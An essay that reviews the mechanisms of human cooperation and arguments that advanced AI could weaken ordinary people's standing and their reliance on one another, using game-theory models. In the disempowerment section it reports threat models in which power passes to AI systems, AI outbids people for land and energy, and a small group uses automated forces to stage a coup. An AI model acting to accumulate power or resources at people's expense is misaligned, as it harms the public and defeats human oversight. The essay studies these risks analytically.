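# Whether advanced AI would erode human cooperation

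## What cooperation is and what sustains it

Human cooperation is behaviour in which one person gives something up so that another person or a group gains. Examples include minding a neighbour's child and paying taxes. Biologists, economists and anthropologists have long tried to explain why cooperation survives when people could often do better for themselves by not cooperating. Much of their answer is that people need one another, so they help those whose help they will want later or whose welfare affects their own. Rulers have had similar reasons to look after populations whose work, taxes and military service they relied on. If artificial intelligence (AI) supplied most of what people now supply, it would weaken some of these reasons. Whether cooperation would weaken too is disputed.

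AI could affect several causes of cooperation at once, and in opposite directions. People who can get advice, labour or company from a machine need their neighbours less. But AI also makes people's behaviour easier to predict, and Bryson (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence and Pro-Social Behaviour*, argued that better prediction increases the benefit of investing in groups, and so people's willingness to do it. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, leave open whether AI will strengthen or weaken cooperation. They expect AI systems to take part in reciprocal dealings, build reputations and help form norms, and they call for research on how this will alter the mechanisms that sustain cooperation. This section first describes those mechanisms and what each requires.

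### A definition and a game

Cooperation here means doing something that benefits another person or a group but leaves the actor worse off at the time. Bryson notes that some biologists and philosophers call an act altruistic only if it leaves the actor worse off over a whole lifetime, which in her view never happens in nature. She adopts the wider definition, which is common in economics and biological anthropology. Under that definition, a farmer who helps with a neighbour's harvest in August is cooperating even if he expects help with his own in September.

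Experimenters study the conflict between private and common interest with the public goods game, in which each player can keep money or pay it into a pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* used a version with four players, who each had 20 money units worth five euro cents apiece. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6, so each unit paid in returned 0.4 units to every player, whatever that player had contributed. A player who paid in one unit lost 0.6 units, while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

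If all four players contribute everything, the pot of 80 becomes 128 and each ends with 32. If one player keeps his 20 while the other three contribute everything, the pot of 60 becomes 96, everybody receives 24, and the player who contributed nothing ends with 44. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. The table shows one player's final holdings by how many of the others contribute everything.

| Others who pay in 20 | Player pays in 20 | Player keeps 20 |
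|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

In every row, a player earns 12 units more by keeping the money than by contributing it. A player who thinks only of this round's earnings will keep it whatever the others do, and four such players end with 20 each when they could have had 32. Free-riding means taking a share of what others contribute while contributing little or nothing. Washing-up in a shared flat, fisheries and tax systems all have roughly the same structure as this game.

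### What makes cooperation pay

Several mechanisms can reverse this arithmetic. In what follows, *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the person helped. Suppose two neighbours feed each other's pets during holidays. An hour of work for one saves the other four hours of driving to a kennel, so *c* is 1, *b* is 4, and *c*/*b* is one quarter.

Direct reciprocity is helping someone because that person may later help in return. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed it in 1971 to explain cooperation between unrelated animals. If *w* is the chance, after each exchange, that the same two will meet again, they can expect 1/(1 − *w*) exchanges. When two neighbours each keep helping as long as the other does, each gains *b* − *c* per exchange. A neighbour who accepts help once and never returns it gains *b* and then nothing. Reciprocating is better when (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) is greater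 than *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*. For the pet owners, the chance of meeting again has to exceed one in four, a condition that a family about to move away does not meet.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments to find out which strategy does best in such repeated dealings. Both were won by tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. But when two players both use it, one accidental defection can set off a long run of retaliation. More forgiving strategies cope better with mistakes, and one of them overlooks a defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, or three times in four for the pet owners. The inequality shows when a community of reciprocators can hold out against people who only take, but it does not guarantee that cooperation gets started.

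Indirect reciprocity is helping someone because a good reputation brings help from third parties. A builder who returns to fix a leak for free, for a customer about to emigrate, can expect nothing more from that customer, but the neighbours will hear of it. Let *q* be the chance of knowing a partner's reputation, and suppose that people help everyone except those they know to be selfish. A helpful person earns *b* − *c* per encounter, while a selfish person gets help only from those who don't know their reputation, which is worth (1 − *q*)*b*. Helpfulness wins when *q* > *c*/*b*. This is the same threshold as for direct reciprocity, but it applies to the chance of knowing a partner's reputation instead of the chance of meeting again. Indirect reciprocity demands more of people because they have to remember their own dealings and also keep up with everyone else's, largely through gossip.

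Unlike both kinds of reciprocity, mutual dependence can sustain help that nobody notices or responds to. Each side loses something if the other fares badly or withdraws. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* explains the idea with the plainest case, two people who must work together for their livelihood. In Gilbert Roberts's formula, helping leaves the helper better off when *s* × *b* > *c*, where *s* is the helper's stake in the other person, meaning the share of that person's gain that comes back to the helper. A pet owner whose income depended on the neighbour's good health, with a stake above one quarter, would feed the animals even if the neighbour never found out.

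A person's stake in someone else is specific to their relationship. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) points out that one person may depend on another far more than the other depends on them, and that a stake shrinks when somebody is about to leave or loses a skill that others relied on. Of the conditions that sustain cooperation, having a stake in one another is the most important for the question of AI, because a machine that does a person's work may lower the stake that others have in that person.

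Barclay and colleagues illustrate the idea with the Martu, Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert. Martu women hunt small animals in parties that set out from a common hearth. When they return, each hunter divides her catch with her partner and then shares it among everyone present until the portions are about equal. Better hunters give away a larger proportion of their catch and get no extra meat in return. The women say that what they gain is *pukurrpa*, the happiness and trust of a close group, in which a friend will mind the children and fetch enough firewood for two. Barclay and colleagues interpret the sharing as a signal that a hunter values the others, who can therefore trust her. In their mathematical model, such signals can stay honest. The Martu case inspired the model, so it is not an independent test of it.

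Kinship is one source of a stake. The older rule for relatives has the same form as Roberts's, with relatedness, *r*, in place of *s*, so helping is worthwhile when *r* × *b* > *c*. Relatedness is one half between full siblings and one eighth between cousins, so an hour spent helping a sister is worthwhile if it saves her more than two hours, and an hour spent helping a cousin if it saves more than eight. Grandparents who look after a grandchild on weekdays are a familiar example, though the rule concerns the reproduction of genes and doesn't assume that people make this calculation.

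Partner choice, the freedom to leave one partner for another, discourages cheating because people can walk away from a cheat. But Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, shows in a mathematical model that it also lowers people's stake in their existing partners. Suppose a partnership gives each side 2 units a round and has an 80 per cent chance of lasting from one round to the next, for an expected total of 10 units. One partner runs into trouble, and the other can give up 1 unit to guarantee that he stays in business for the next round. If no replacement is available, the help is worth 2 units to the helper, because it removes a 20 per cent chance of losing a partnership worth 10. If there is a 60 per cent chance of finding an equally good replacement, the loss would matter only 40 per cent of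 the time, so the help is worth 0.8 units, less than the 1 unit given up.

The chance of winning new partners, however, makes visible help more valuable when onlookers treat a refusal to help as a warning. A café owner with only one reliable baker may quietly lend him money through a bad winter. If she had ten bakers to choose from, she would probably buy elsewhere instead, but she might still sponsor the street party, where others can see her generosity. The model is abstract, but Barclay also reports experiments in which people were less willing to save an existing partner when a good alternative was available.

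### How people behave in groups

These inequalities describe when helping brings a net benefit, but people also help when it does not. *Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization* reports that in dictator games, where one person decides alone how much money to give to an anonymous stranger, people give away 28 per cent of the money on average and 63 per cent give something. Evolutionary theory can explain why people became disposed to help, but they do not calculate a cost-benefit ratio every time they do so.

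The most common disposition in groups is conditional cooperation, which means contributing when others contribute and stopping when they stop. Flatmates will wash up for months while everyone does a share, but once one person gives up, the others soon stop too. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, asked participants in advance how much they would pay into a public good for each level of contribution by the others. This method separates people's willingness to contribute from their expectations of the group. In the first study, 48.9 per cent were conditional cooperators, 26.6 per cent would contribute nothing whatever the others did, and the rest fitted neither description. A second study found similar proportions. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications of the original experiment of this type,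 with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was again the main pattern, free-riding was frequent, and very few people gave regardless of what others did.

Cooperation in a population of this kind is fragile. Conditional cooperators match the contributions they see, free-riders lower those contributions, and giving tends to decline over repeated rounds. The pattern does not seem to depend on everyone in the group being human. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people and one computer program in each four-player group, telling some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. Over ten rounds, the 236 participants followed what the group had contributed in the previous round, and any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens out of 100. However, participants saw only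 the group's total, so they could not have singled out the AI for different treatment.

Punishment can stop contributions from falling. In many public goods experiments, players can pay to reduce the earnings of someone who has contributed too little. In the first study by Weber and colleagues, each unit spent took two away from the target. An everyday example is a colleague who tells off a shirker in front of the team and puts up with the bad atmosphere afterwards. Free-riders in the study punished low contributors about as often and as heavily as conditional cooperators did, and reported similar anger, even though they could have left others to pay for punishment that benefits everyone. Only 22 free-riders played the version with punishment, but the result suggests that more people are ready to enforce a norm than to follow it unprompted.

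### Why large societies need institutions

Gossip and scolding work among people who know one another, but they work less well as social complexity increases. Social complexity means the scale of a society and the extent of its government, hierarchy and division of labour. Researchers often measure it by counting the levels of authority above the local community. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* describes complex societies as having larger populations over wider territories, with more political and economic institutions. In Seshat, a database of past societies, size has tended to rise together with the capacities of government, record-keeping and exchange. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* suggests that societies usually grew in size first and could then outgrow their writing and exchange systems until these caught up.

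Group size makes reciprocity difficult even with four players. In the game above, a player who responds to a free-rider by keeping her own 20 units reduces his payoff by 8, but she also reduces the payoffs of the two players who did nothing wrong by 8 each. They may then retaliate. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2016), in *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem*, attribute the failure of reciprocal strategies in groups to this sort of coordination problem: reciprocators cannot easily agree on who should act against a free-rider, some end up worse off than others, and those who lose out become discouraged. The researchers' remedy was to build the reciprocal response into the rules of the game, so that no player had to organise it.

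*Cultural group selection and human cooperation* defines institutions as mechanisms that structure people's dealings with each other and change the payoffs to cooperating and defecting. For example, if a tax office takes 15 units from anyone who fails to pay into the pot, the free-rider's 44 becomes 29, which is less than the 32 he would have had by contributing. Any fine above 12 would leave him worse off than if he had contributed. The taxpayers don't need to know or like one another, as long as the office can see who has paid and can collect.

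Scholars disagree about how much reciprocity sustains cooperation in large societies. Some argue that reciprocity is realistic only in pairs and small groups, and that large societies owe their cooperation to other forces, such as competition between groups with different cultures. Lehmann, Powers and van Schaik (2022) reply in *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* that cooperating can be in people's interest in a group of any size if they care about the future, have enough information about what others have done, and do not know when their dealings will end. In their account, societies from mobile foragers to liberal democracies met these conditions in four ways: people live in small units nested inside larger ones, neighbours and colleagues watch each other, a central power can coerce, and formal rules state what everyone owes.

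*Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that shows how pairwise games nested within a large group can support cooperation. About 39 people at a time played a public goods game. After each round, everyone also played a two-person game with each of two neighbours, in which each player could help the other at a cost. Participants withdrew help from neighbours who had given little to the large group, and low contributors gave more to the group after both neighbours had stopped helping them.

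In their survey, Lehmann and colleagues interpret history through game theory but do not test the theory against its rivals. They concede that it permits a great many stable outcomes and cannot predict which one a society will reach. Regardless of these limits, personal reciprocity alone does not hold a large society together, and coercive institutions let some people decide what others must contribute and what they get back.

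### Three things that could erode

A claim that AI will erode cooperation may refer to people's willingness to cooperate, the practice of cooperation, or the standing of ordinary people. Willingness is people's readiness to give something up for others when nothing forces them to. Practice is how much they actually contribute. Standing is how far people outside the elites can claim protection, income and a say, instead of receiving them as favours. The elites are the small group that controls a society's government, armed force, wealth or main technologies. Willingness, practice and standing often go together, but they do not have to.

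People can cooperate more without becoming more willing to cooperate. When punishment was impossible, 78 per cent of the free-riders studied by Weber and colleagues contributed nothing to the pot, and the free-riders' average contribution was 1.85 units, against 7.39 for conditional cooperators. When punishment was possible, the free-riders gave nearly as much as the conditional cooperators. Weber and colleagues see no reason to infer that the free-riders had become more willing to cooperate, since fear of punishment is enough to explain the increase. A state with perfect surveillance could in principle get full contributions from a population that had no willingness left.

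People can also remain willing to cooperate after they have largely stopped doing so. A conditional cooperator who has become pessimistic about other people contributes little, so researchers who record only contributions cannot tell such a person from a free-rider. A false rumour that everyone else has stopped contributing would be enough to make conditional cooperators cut their contributions, and good evidence to the contrary might lead them to contribute again.

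People may also become less willing to cooperate even when what they stand to gain stays the same. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 jointly liable borrowing groups in Sierra Leone for up to five years. If a group, usually of five people, did not repay its loan in full, every member lost access to future credit. Contributions started high, then fell by an average of 0.64 per cent a month among groups that went on to another loan. When a new loan began and staff reminded members of their duties, contributions jumped by 4.24 per cent, although membership and incentives were largely the same. They then fell again, faster each time. Borrowers spoke of being relaxed or tired of paying. Sabin and colleagues found that neither learning, strategic calculation nor lack of money explained the pattern. So if cooperation falls after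 AI spreads, the cause could be this kind of gradual decline rather than AI.

People can lose standing while cooperating with each other as much as before. Imagine tenants on an estate who share tools, look after one another's children and mend the road together. Their landlord has always kept rents bearable because he needs the tenants' work at harvest. He then buys machines that bring in the crop. In terms of the earlier formula, he no longer has a stake in the tenants, though they still have a stake in one another. They help each other as much as ever, perhaps more now that times are harder, but they can no longer threaten to withhold their work. Unless the law protects them, he can raise the rent or evict them.

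### What "advanced AI" means

Advanced AI here means AI that can do most of the economically and militarily important work that people do. The definition depends on what work the AI can take over, so a program that outperformed every mathematician but could not run a hospital ward or defend a border would not meet it. A much less intelligent program that could do both of those jobs might come close.

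Present systems do not meet the definition of advanced AI. Han and colleagues describe them as increasingly autonomous, with people handing them more tasks and responsibilities. Mutzner and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey report in which nine out of ten organisations said they used AI regularly, but people in those organisations still do most of the work. Evidence about how advanced AI would affect cooperation is therefore indirect. It comes from weaker systems, experiments and past societies whose rulers could do without much of the population.

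## The case that cooperation declines when ordinary people are no longer needed

The landlord who bought harvesting machines no longer had a reason to keep rents bearable. Three works from 2025 apply the same reasoning to whole societies. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people largely because they need them, and that advanced AI could end that need. They differ on who would hold the power that people lost and how likely this is to happen.

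### Three versions of the argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view that the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well. People steer all three deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, but all three also need human work and thought to keep going. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than their deliberate choices do. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. In one of their examples, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and she can afford it because she works for pay too. If machines did all this work, most people would lose their wages, and producers would have less reason to make what those people want.

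People could lose control without anyone planning it. A firm adopts AI because its competitors do, and a ministry adopts it because it costs less than clerks. Kulveit and colleagues think power could eventually pass to the AI systems themselves, leaving company directors and politicians with as little influence as everyone else. At worst, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford necessities.

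In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect a small number of people to stay in charge, at least for a while. They compare income from AI with income from oil. A government that lives mainly on oil revenue gains little from educating its citizens, because it does not depend on taxing what they earn. Drago and Laine think this weak incentive partly explains the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. They expect a government that lived on taxes from AI companies to treat its people worse still, since oil fields need some workers and eventually run dry.

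In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) focuses on the ties between social classes. A medieval lord depended on a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and the peasants who grew his food, and custom gave him obligations towards them. The owner of enough robots could do without all of these people. Carvalho imagines wealthy families who make their own food, clothing and entertainment in "isolated palace households" and rarely deal with the public.

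These accounts differ on how much revenue governments would have. Drago and Laine expect governments to receive large revenues from AI companies and have no incentive to share them. Carvalho expects governments to struggle to raise revenue at all, because a family that makes everything at home sells nothing and pays no wages. Voters might force a government with large revenues to pay everyone an income, but they couldn't if it had no money.

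Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome with disastrous consequences. Drago and Laine think the intelligence curse will happen by default, but that the right institutions and technologies could prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial. Staff at the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours summarise the argument in *Gradual disempowerment* and recommend more research on it, but say they are very uncertain how likely any of its scenarios are.

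### The argument in steps

Leaving aside these differences, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AI comes to do most of the work that people now do for pay.
2. AI also takes over from soldiers, police and officials.
3. Elites then gain little from investing in people.
4. People can no longer get their way by striking, withholding taxes or refusing orders.
5. Public services and shared institutions decay.
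6. People stop contributing to them.

The steps of the argument up to the decay of public services concern the standing of ordinary people. Only the last step, that people stop contributing, concerns cooperation among the public, and the three works argue for it least.

### Replacing workers

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left the thinking to people. A calculator adds figures, but somebody still has to know which figures to add. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both the tasks and the thinking. Carvalho compares the job market to a ladder. Workers whom machines displaced from heavy labour could climb to jobs that required intelligence, but there may be no rung above those. Employers will also find AI attractive because they can copy it, run it day and night, and pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it.

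People may also stop acquiring the skills that would let them compete. Carvalho gives the example of AlphaCode, Google DeepMind's programming system. Its first version performed about as well as the median entrant in coding competitions, and the 2023 version beat 85 per cent of entrants. A student who reads this is less likely to learn to code. If many students reason the same way, the next generation will contain fewer good programmers, and the same system will beat a larger share of programmers without having improved. This is a conjecture, and Carvalho himself cites evidence that AI currently makes people more productive in customer support, diagnostic medicine and software development.

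The usual objection is that people have feared every wave of automation, yet each has created more jobs than it destroyed. *Politics must reckon with the looming end of work under AI*, a commentary in the security-policy outlet The Strategist, replies that the new jobs need not go to humans. If AI is better than people at future tasks as well as present ones, employers will give it the new jobs too. The history of automation therefore cannot settle the matter. Economists disagree about whether AI will become better than people at nearly everything. Carvalho notes that in 2023 Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson expected AI to lower many people's wages but not to cause mass joblessness.

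Another objection is that customers will insist on people for some work, as most parents would rather leave their children with a human teacher. Drago and Laine answer that the demand for teachers may survive even if the incentive to fund schools disappears. This answer assumes that governments have already stopped spending on people and that parents have no money of their own. If ordinary families kept savings, shares or a public income, they could go on hiring one another.

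Employers still needed people in 2026. Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60 per cent of US GDP has gone to pay for labour for more than a century, and they suggest monitoring this share together with the share that goes to AI. Wages are a less reliable guide. In their simplified projection, based on earlier economic simulations, wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete, so good wages now would not refute the premise that ordinary people will stop being needed.

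Strikes are another kind of evidence, because a strike has force only while the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, mentions unions in the creative industries that have bargained and gone on strike over AI, including the Writers Guild of America in 2023. Jedlička also says that the public may blame AI for lay-offs with other causes, such as bad business decisions. News of lay-offs is therefore weak evidence that machines have replaced anyone.

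### Replacing soldiers, police and officials

A government that needed no workers might still need people to defend it and carry out its orders. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this need restrains a government. It cannot do too much harm to the families it recruits from, because soldiers and police can overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. Officials have a milder version of the same power, since they decide how strictly to apply a rule. AI systems, provided the government really controls them, do not take bribes, build their own following or object on grounds of conscience. Rulers therefore have a reason to prefer them, and military rivalry gives them another.

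Constitutional limits on power may be less effective against a government staffed by AI. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi that existing checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and that someone with a vast, fast AI workforce might get round them. Hadshar has described to 80,000 Hours a scenario in which elections continue and the candidate who offers voters the most material benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

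Power could also become concentrated suddenly. Tom Davidson, another researcher interviewed by 80,000 Hours, has described how a tiny group could use AI to seize control in a coup. Coup plotters normally need many soldiers to join in and the rest to stay in barracks, but with automated forces they would mainly need control of the machines. Such a coup could happen well before AI had replaced most workers. Whether AI replaces soldiers or workers first matters because rulers who no longer needed human soldiers might still need nurses, engineers and farm workers, and so would still have a reason to keep them healthy and trained.

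Other parts of society might hold such a government back, as voters and courts restrain ministers and the state regulates companies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these parts of society all influence one another, with no built-in tendency to favour the public. They cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and popular attitudes. The example is less one-sided than they suggest, because many governments eventually taxed and restricted smoking despite the lobbying.

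Jedlička objects that countries differ too much for a single "global and permanent" loss of power, a phrase he takes from Kulveit and colleagues. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and may soften the effects, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how fast AI spreads. The usual reply is that competition between states would limit these differences. Drago and Laine argue that states cannot freely choose how to organise themselves, because those that choose an uncompetitive form lose out to rivals. But that would take time, and a large and wealthy bloc could probably withstand some inefficiency for decades.

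### What a ruler gains from spending on people

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations care about people for two reasons: people bring in money, and they can affect who stays in power. They point to Silicon Valley technology companies that do their engineers' laundry. The service hardly raises revenue, but it may keep an engineer from leaving for a competitor. Governments build schools and courts for broadly similar reasons, because skilled and secure citizens earn more and pay more tax.

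A simple model, invented here for illustration, shows how strongly this incentive depends on what people can earn. A ruler spends an amount *g* on each person's schooling, health care and roads. With that support a person earns 2*w*√*g*, where *w* measures how productive people are, and each further unit of spending adds less than the one before. The ruler taxes earnings at a rate *t*, which leaves him 2*tw*√*g* − *g* per person after the spending. An extra unit of spending brings in *tw*/√*g* in tax, which is more than the unit spent until √*g* reaches *tw*. The ruler therefore keeps the most by spending *g* = (*tw*)² on each person.

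Suppose the tax rate *t* is 0.4 and people's productivity *w* is 100. The ruler spends 1,600 on each person, who then earns 8,000 and pays 3,200 in tax. If AI reduces *w* to 20, the ruler spends only 64 on each person. A fall in productivity to one fifth of its former level therefore cuts spending to one twenty-fifth.

Rulers may also care about their subjects or fear them. Adding 2*k*√*g* to the ruler's gain accounts for both motives, where *k* is larger for a kinder or more frightened ruler. The ruler's best choice is then *g* = (*tw* + *k*)².

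| Spending per person | People are productive (*w* = 100) | People's work has lost value (*w* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue is the only motive (*k* = 0) | 1,600 | 64 |
| Care or fear also counts (*k* = 10) | 2,500 | 324 |

Care or fear makes the fall smaller but doesn't prevent it. At *w* = 20 the kinder ruler spends 324 on each person and gets 288 back in tax, so he needs other income to cover the difference. To keep spending 2,500, he would need a *k* of 42, more than four times its earlier value.

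Income from AI does not by itself lower the ruler's spending on people in this model. Suppose AI companies pay him a huge fixed sum every year. He receives it whatever he spends on people, so it doesn't affect his best choice. With *w* still at 100, he keeps spending 1,600 because schools still pay for themselves. People lose out when their own productivity falls. If AI instead raised *w* to 150, a ruler interested only in revenue would spend 3,600.

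This exposes a gap in the comparison with oil. Oil does not make teachers or engineers less capable, so an oil-rich ruler could still profit from educating and taxing them. Easy money must therefore affect his spending in some other way. He may stop bothering to collect taxes, and if *t* drops from 0.4 to 0.1 while *w* stays at 100, spending without care or fear falls to 100. Or he may spend the money on guards and cameras, which reduce his fear of revolt and so lower *k*. Drago and Laine also expect AI to do people's jobs better and more cheaply, and their argument depends mostly on that claim.

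Several objections concern the ruler's motives. Norway has plenty of oil and looks after its citizens very well, and even autocracies with similar oil wealth have differed widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine accept the case of Norway but note that it was a stable democracy with a capable and honest civil service before it found oil, and they doubt that many countries could match Norway in time.

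Drago and Laine also argue that companies might not need ordinary people as customers. The owners of land, energy, data centres and robots could trade with each other and direct production towards their own projects, such as settling Mars or gaining territory. Such an economy is possible in principle, but this doesn't explain why the owners would want to exclude everyone else.

Finally, AI might create so much wealth that even a tiny share would keep everyone in comfort. Drago and Laine welcome this possibility but would not rely on it, because greed and rivalry between states can persist at any level of wealth. A government that spends its AI revenue on a basic income has less for its army than a rival that provides no basic income. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that people might even come to think it irresponsible to support "legacy" humans if the same resources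 could support perhaps millions of virtual beings. That depends on a change in moral outlook that is very hard to predict.

### Strikes, taxes and refused orders

Workers can stop production by striking, and if enough taxpayers refuse to pay, the government runs short of money. These threats don't work against someone who doesn't need the workers or the tax. Carvalho argues that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries conceded votes and public services partly because unrest endangered their safety and their factories, but a general strike would not stop automated factories.

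AI may also help governments suppress protest. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after episodes of unrest, and that the purchases quelled it. These governments still need their people's labour, so surveillance can weaken the public's bargaining power long before anyone automates the economy.

People without jobs would have time to organise. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that citizens living on a basic income might become something like full-time activists, because persuading the government to give their group a larger payment would be the only way to get ahead. Members of each group would cooperate a great deal with one another, but they would do so to gain at the expense of other groups.

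Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that *Gradual Disempowerment* portrays people as far too passive. He reads it as an account in which each change reinforces the next and hardly anything pushes back. He recalls the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers broke threshing machines. He expects AI to set people who live off the AI industry against people who have lost their work or their independence to it. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

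Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but expect that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might foresee unrest and stop it before it had any effect. Drago and Laine add that a government can withdraw concessions made under threat once the threat has passed, and that cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived.

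Jedlička's argument about timing is harder to answer. People act on what they expect, as when depositors hear a rumour that a bank will fail, withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Workers who expect AI to make them dispensable have every reason to act while employers and governments still need them. They could use the threat of strikes to press for legal rights, public ownership of AI or a guaranteed income. Jedlička and those he criticises disagree mainly about whether such gains would last after people had lost the power to strike. Past revolts cannot settle this, because the governments that faced them still needed their populations.

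### Public services without a paying public

Carvalho explains the decay of public services with the example of a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays its staff and uses the profit to buy food and hire gardeners. The government collects corporate, income, payroll and consumption taxes on this activity. Then the family converts the factory to make robots, which cook, clean and grow food on the family's land. Nobody sells anything or earns a wage, so there is no transaction to tax. But the example leaves out property taxes. The family still has the land and the factory, and neither is easy to hide. If the government could not tax them, it would probably be because it lacked power over the family, not just because it lacked suitable tax laws.

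Goods that are now open to everyone could become available only to a few. For example, Carvalho suggests that a group of wealthy families might fund research into ageing and keep it to themselves. As rich and poor stopped working together, they would also lose the shared identity and sympathy that support public spending. He thinks this could happen without a monopoly. If AI became so cheap that any country or small firm could run it, the leading AI companies would lose much of their power, but owners of capital would still have little need for workers.

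Redistribution through a basic income would keep services going and protect people from the economy, but it would also make them more dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government depends on people when it lives on their taxes, but has power over them if it pays most of their income. This is a fair warning, though it applies less to redistribution that a government cannot easily reverse. For example, someone who owns shares in an AI company has a legal claim to the dividends, which courts can enforce as long as they remain independent.

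Others hope that AI will help people agree on better arrangements, and 80,000 Hours lists this among the reasons for not treating the problem as pressing. Drago and Laine reply that AI will probably replace labour before institutions are ready to use it for coordination. None of the authors considers the decline inevitable. Carvalho proposes stricter competition policy and choosing some legislators by lot, which would give ordinary people seats that did not depend on anyone needing their work.

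### From neglected people to uncooperative people

The final claim is that people who no longer matter to elites will stop contributing to common goods. Kulveit and colleagues come close to this claim when they observe that states rely largely on voluntary compliance to collect taxes and keep order. But they use this to show that states need their citizens, and don't argue that neglected citizens would stop complying. Drago and Laine focus on what powerful organisations do for people and say little about how people help each other.

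Carvalho goes furthest, expecting that in neighbourhoods where many people lose their jobs to AI, the young will have fewer role models, work habits will weaken and crime will rise. He also expects virtual worlds to draw people away from society. His closest precedent is indigenous peoples under colonial rule, many of whom lost the ability to keep up rituals and ways of working together that had lasted thousands of years. But colonial governments confiscated land, took children from their parents and targeted religious and communal practices. Unemployment does none of this by itself, so we can learn little from the comparison about people who lose their jobs but keep their families, neighbours and customs.

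The public goods game suggests a more direct way for cooperation to decline. When public services decay, each unit that people pay in buys less for the group, as if the game's multiplier had fallen. If the multiplier in the earlier game fell from 1.6 to 0.9, four players who each contributed their 20 units would each end with 18, and would have done better to keep their money. People who stopped contributing at that point might be as willing as ever to contribute to an institution that worked. Visible tax avoidance by the rich could also lead conditional cooperators to contribute less.

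Neither route implies that people would stop helping one another. Like the landlord's tenants, families without wages or public services might rely on their neighbours more than before. The resistance movement that Jedlička expects would also require a lot of cooperation, since its members would have to share money, take risks for each other and limit free-riding. People who stopped paying into a failing state pension scheme could still start a strike fund.

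## The case that people who rely on AI will rely less on each other

Neighbours who start a strike fund, or mind each other's children when public services fail, do so partly because they have nobody else to turn to. If they could turn to AI, they might do less for one another. This could happen without any concentration of power. Even if every household owned an equal share of the AI companies and voted in fair elections, people would have less reason to ask each other for help and less practice in dealing with one another.

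Writers who fear that AI will make people rely less on each other describe two mechanisms. The first is substitution, in which people take to AI the requests they would have taken to a person. The second is habit, in which people who are used to talking to machines start to treat other people differently. Substitution mainly reduces how often people cooperate, while habit could also make them less willing to.

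### When help is available elsewhere

Suppose the giver of a favour loses 2 units and the receiver gains 10. By the rule for direct reciprocity, two neighbours do better by returning favours if the chance that they will meet again exceeds 2/10, or 0.2. Now suppose AI offers free help with the same problems, and that help is worth 7. The neighbours are as skilled and kind as before, and their help is still worth 10, but that is only 3 more than people can get without it. Returning favours is now better only if the chance of meeting again exceeds 2/3, or about 0.67.

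The table extends the example to better and worse AI, for two neighbours whose chance of meeting again is 0.5. The last column shows the help each neighbour gets from any source, minus what that neighbour gives up to do any favours.

| Value of AI's help | What a neighbour's help adds | Chance of meeting again must exceed | Do favours continue? | Net benefit to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.20 | Yes | 8 |
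| 4 | 6 | 0.33 | Yes | 8 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.67 | No | 7 |
| 9 | 1 | No chance is high enough | No | 9 |

The two neighbours each get 8 if they keep helping one another. If AI's help is worth 7, losing the other's future favours is too small a penalty to keep either of them honest, so they get only 7 each and are worse off than with no AI. Once AI's help is worth more than 8, they are better off without the favours, at least if a favour provides nothing besides the help itself.

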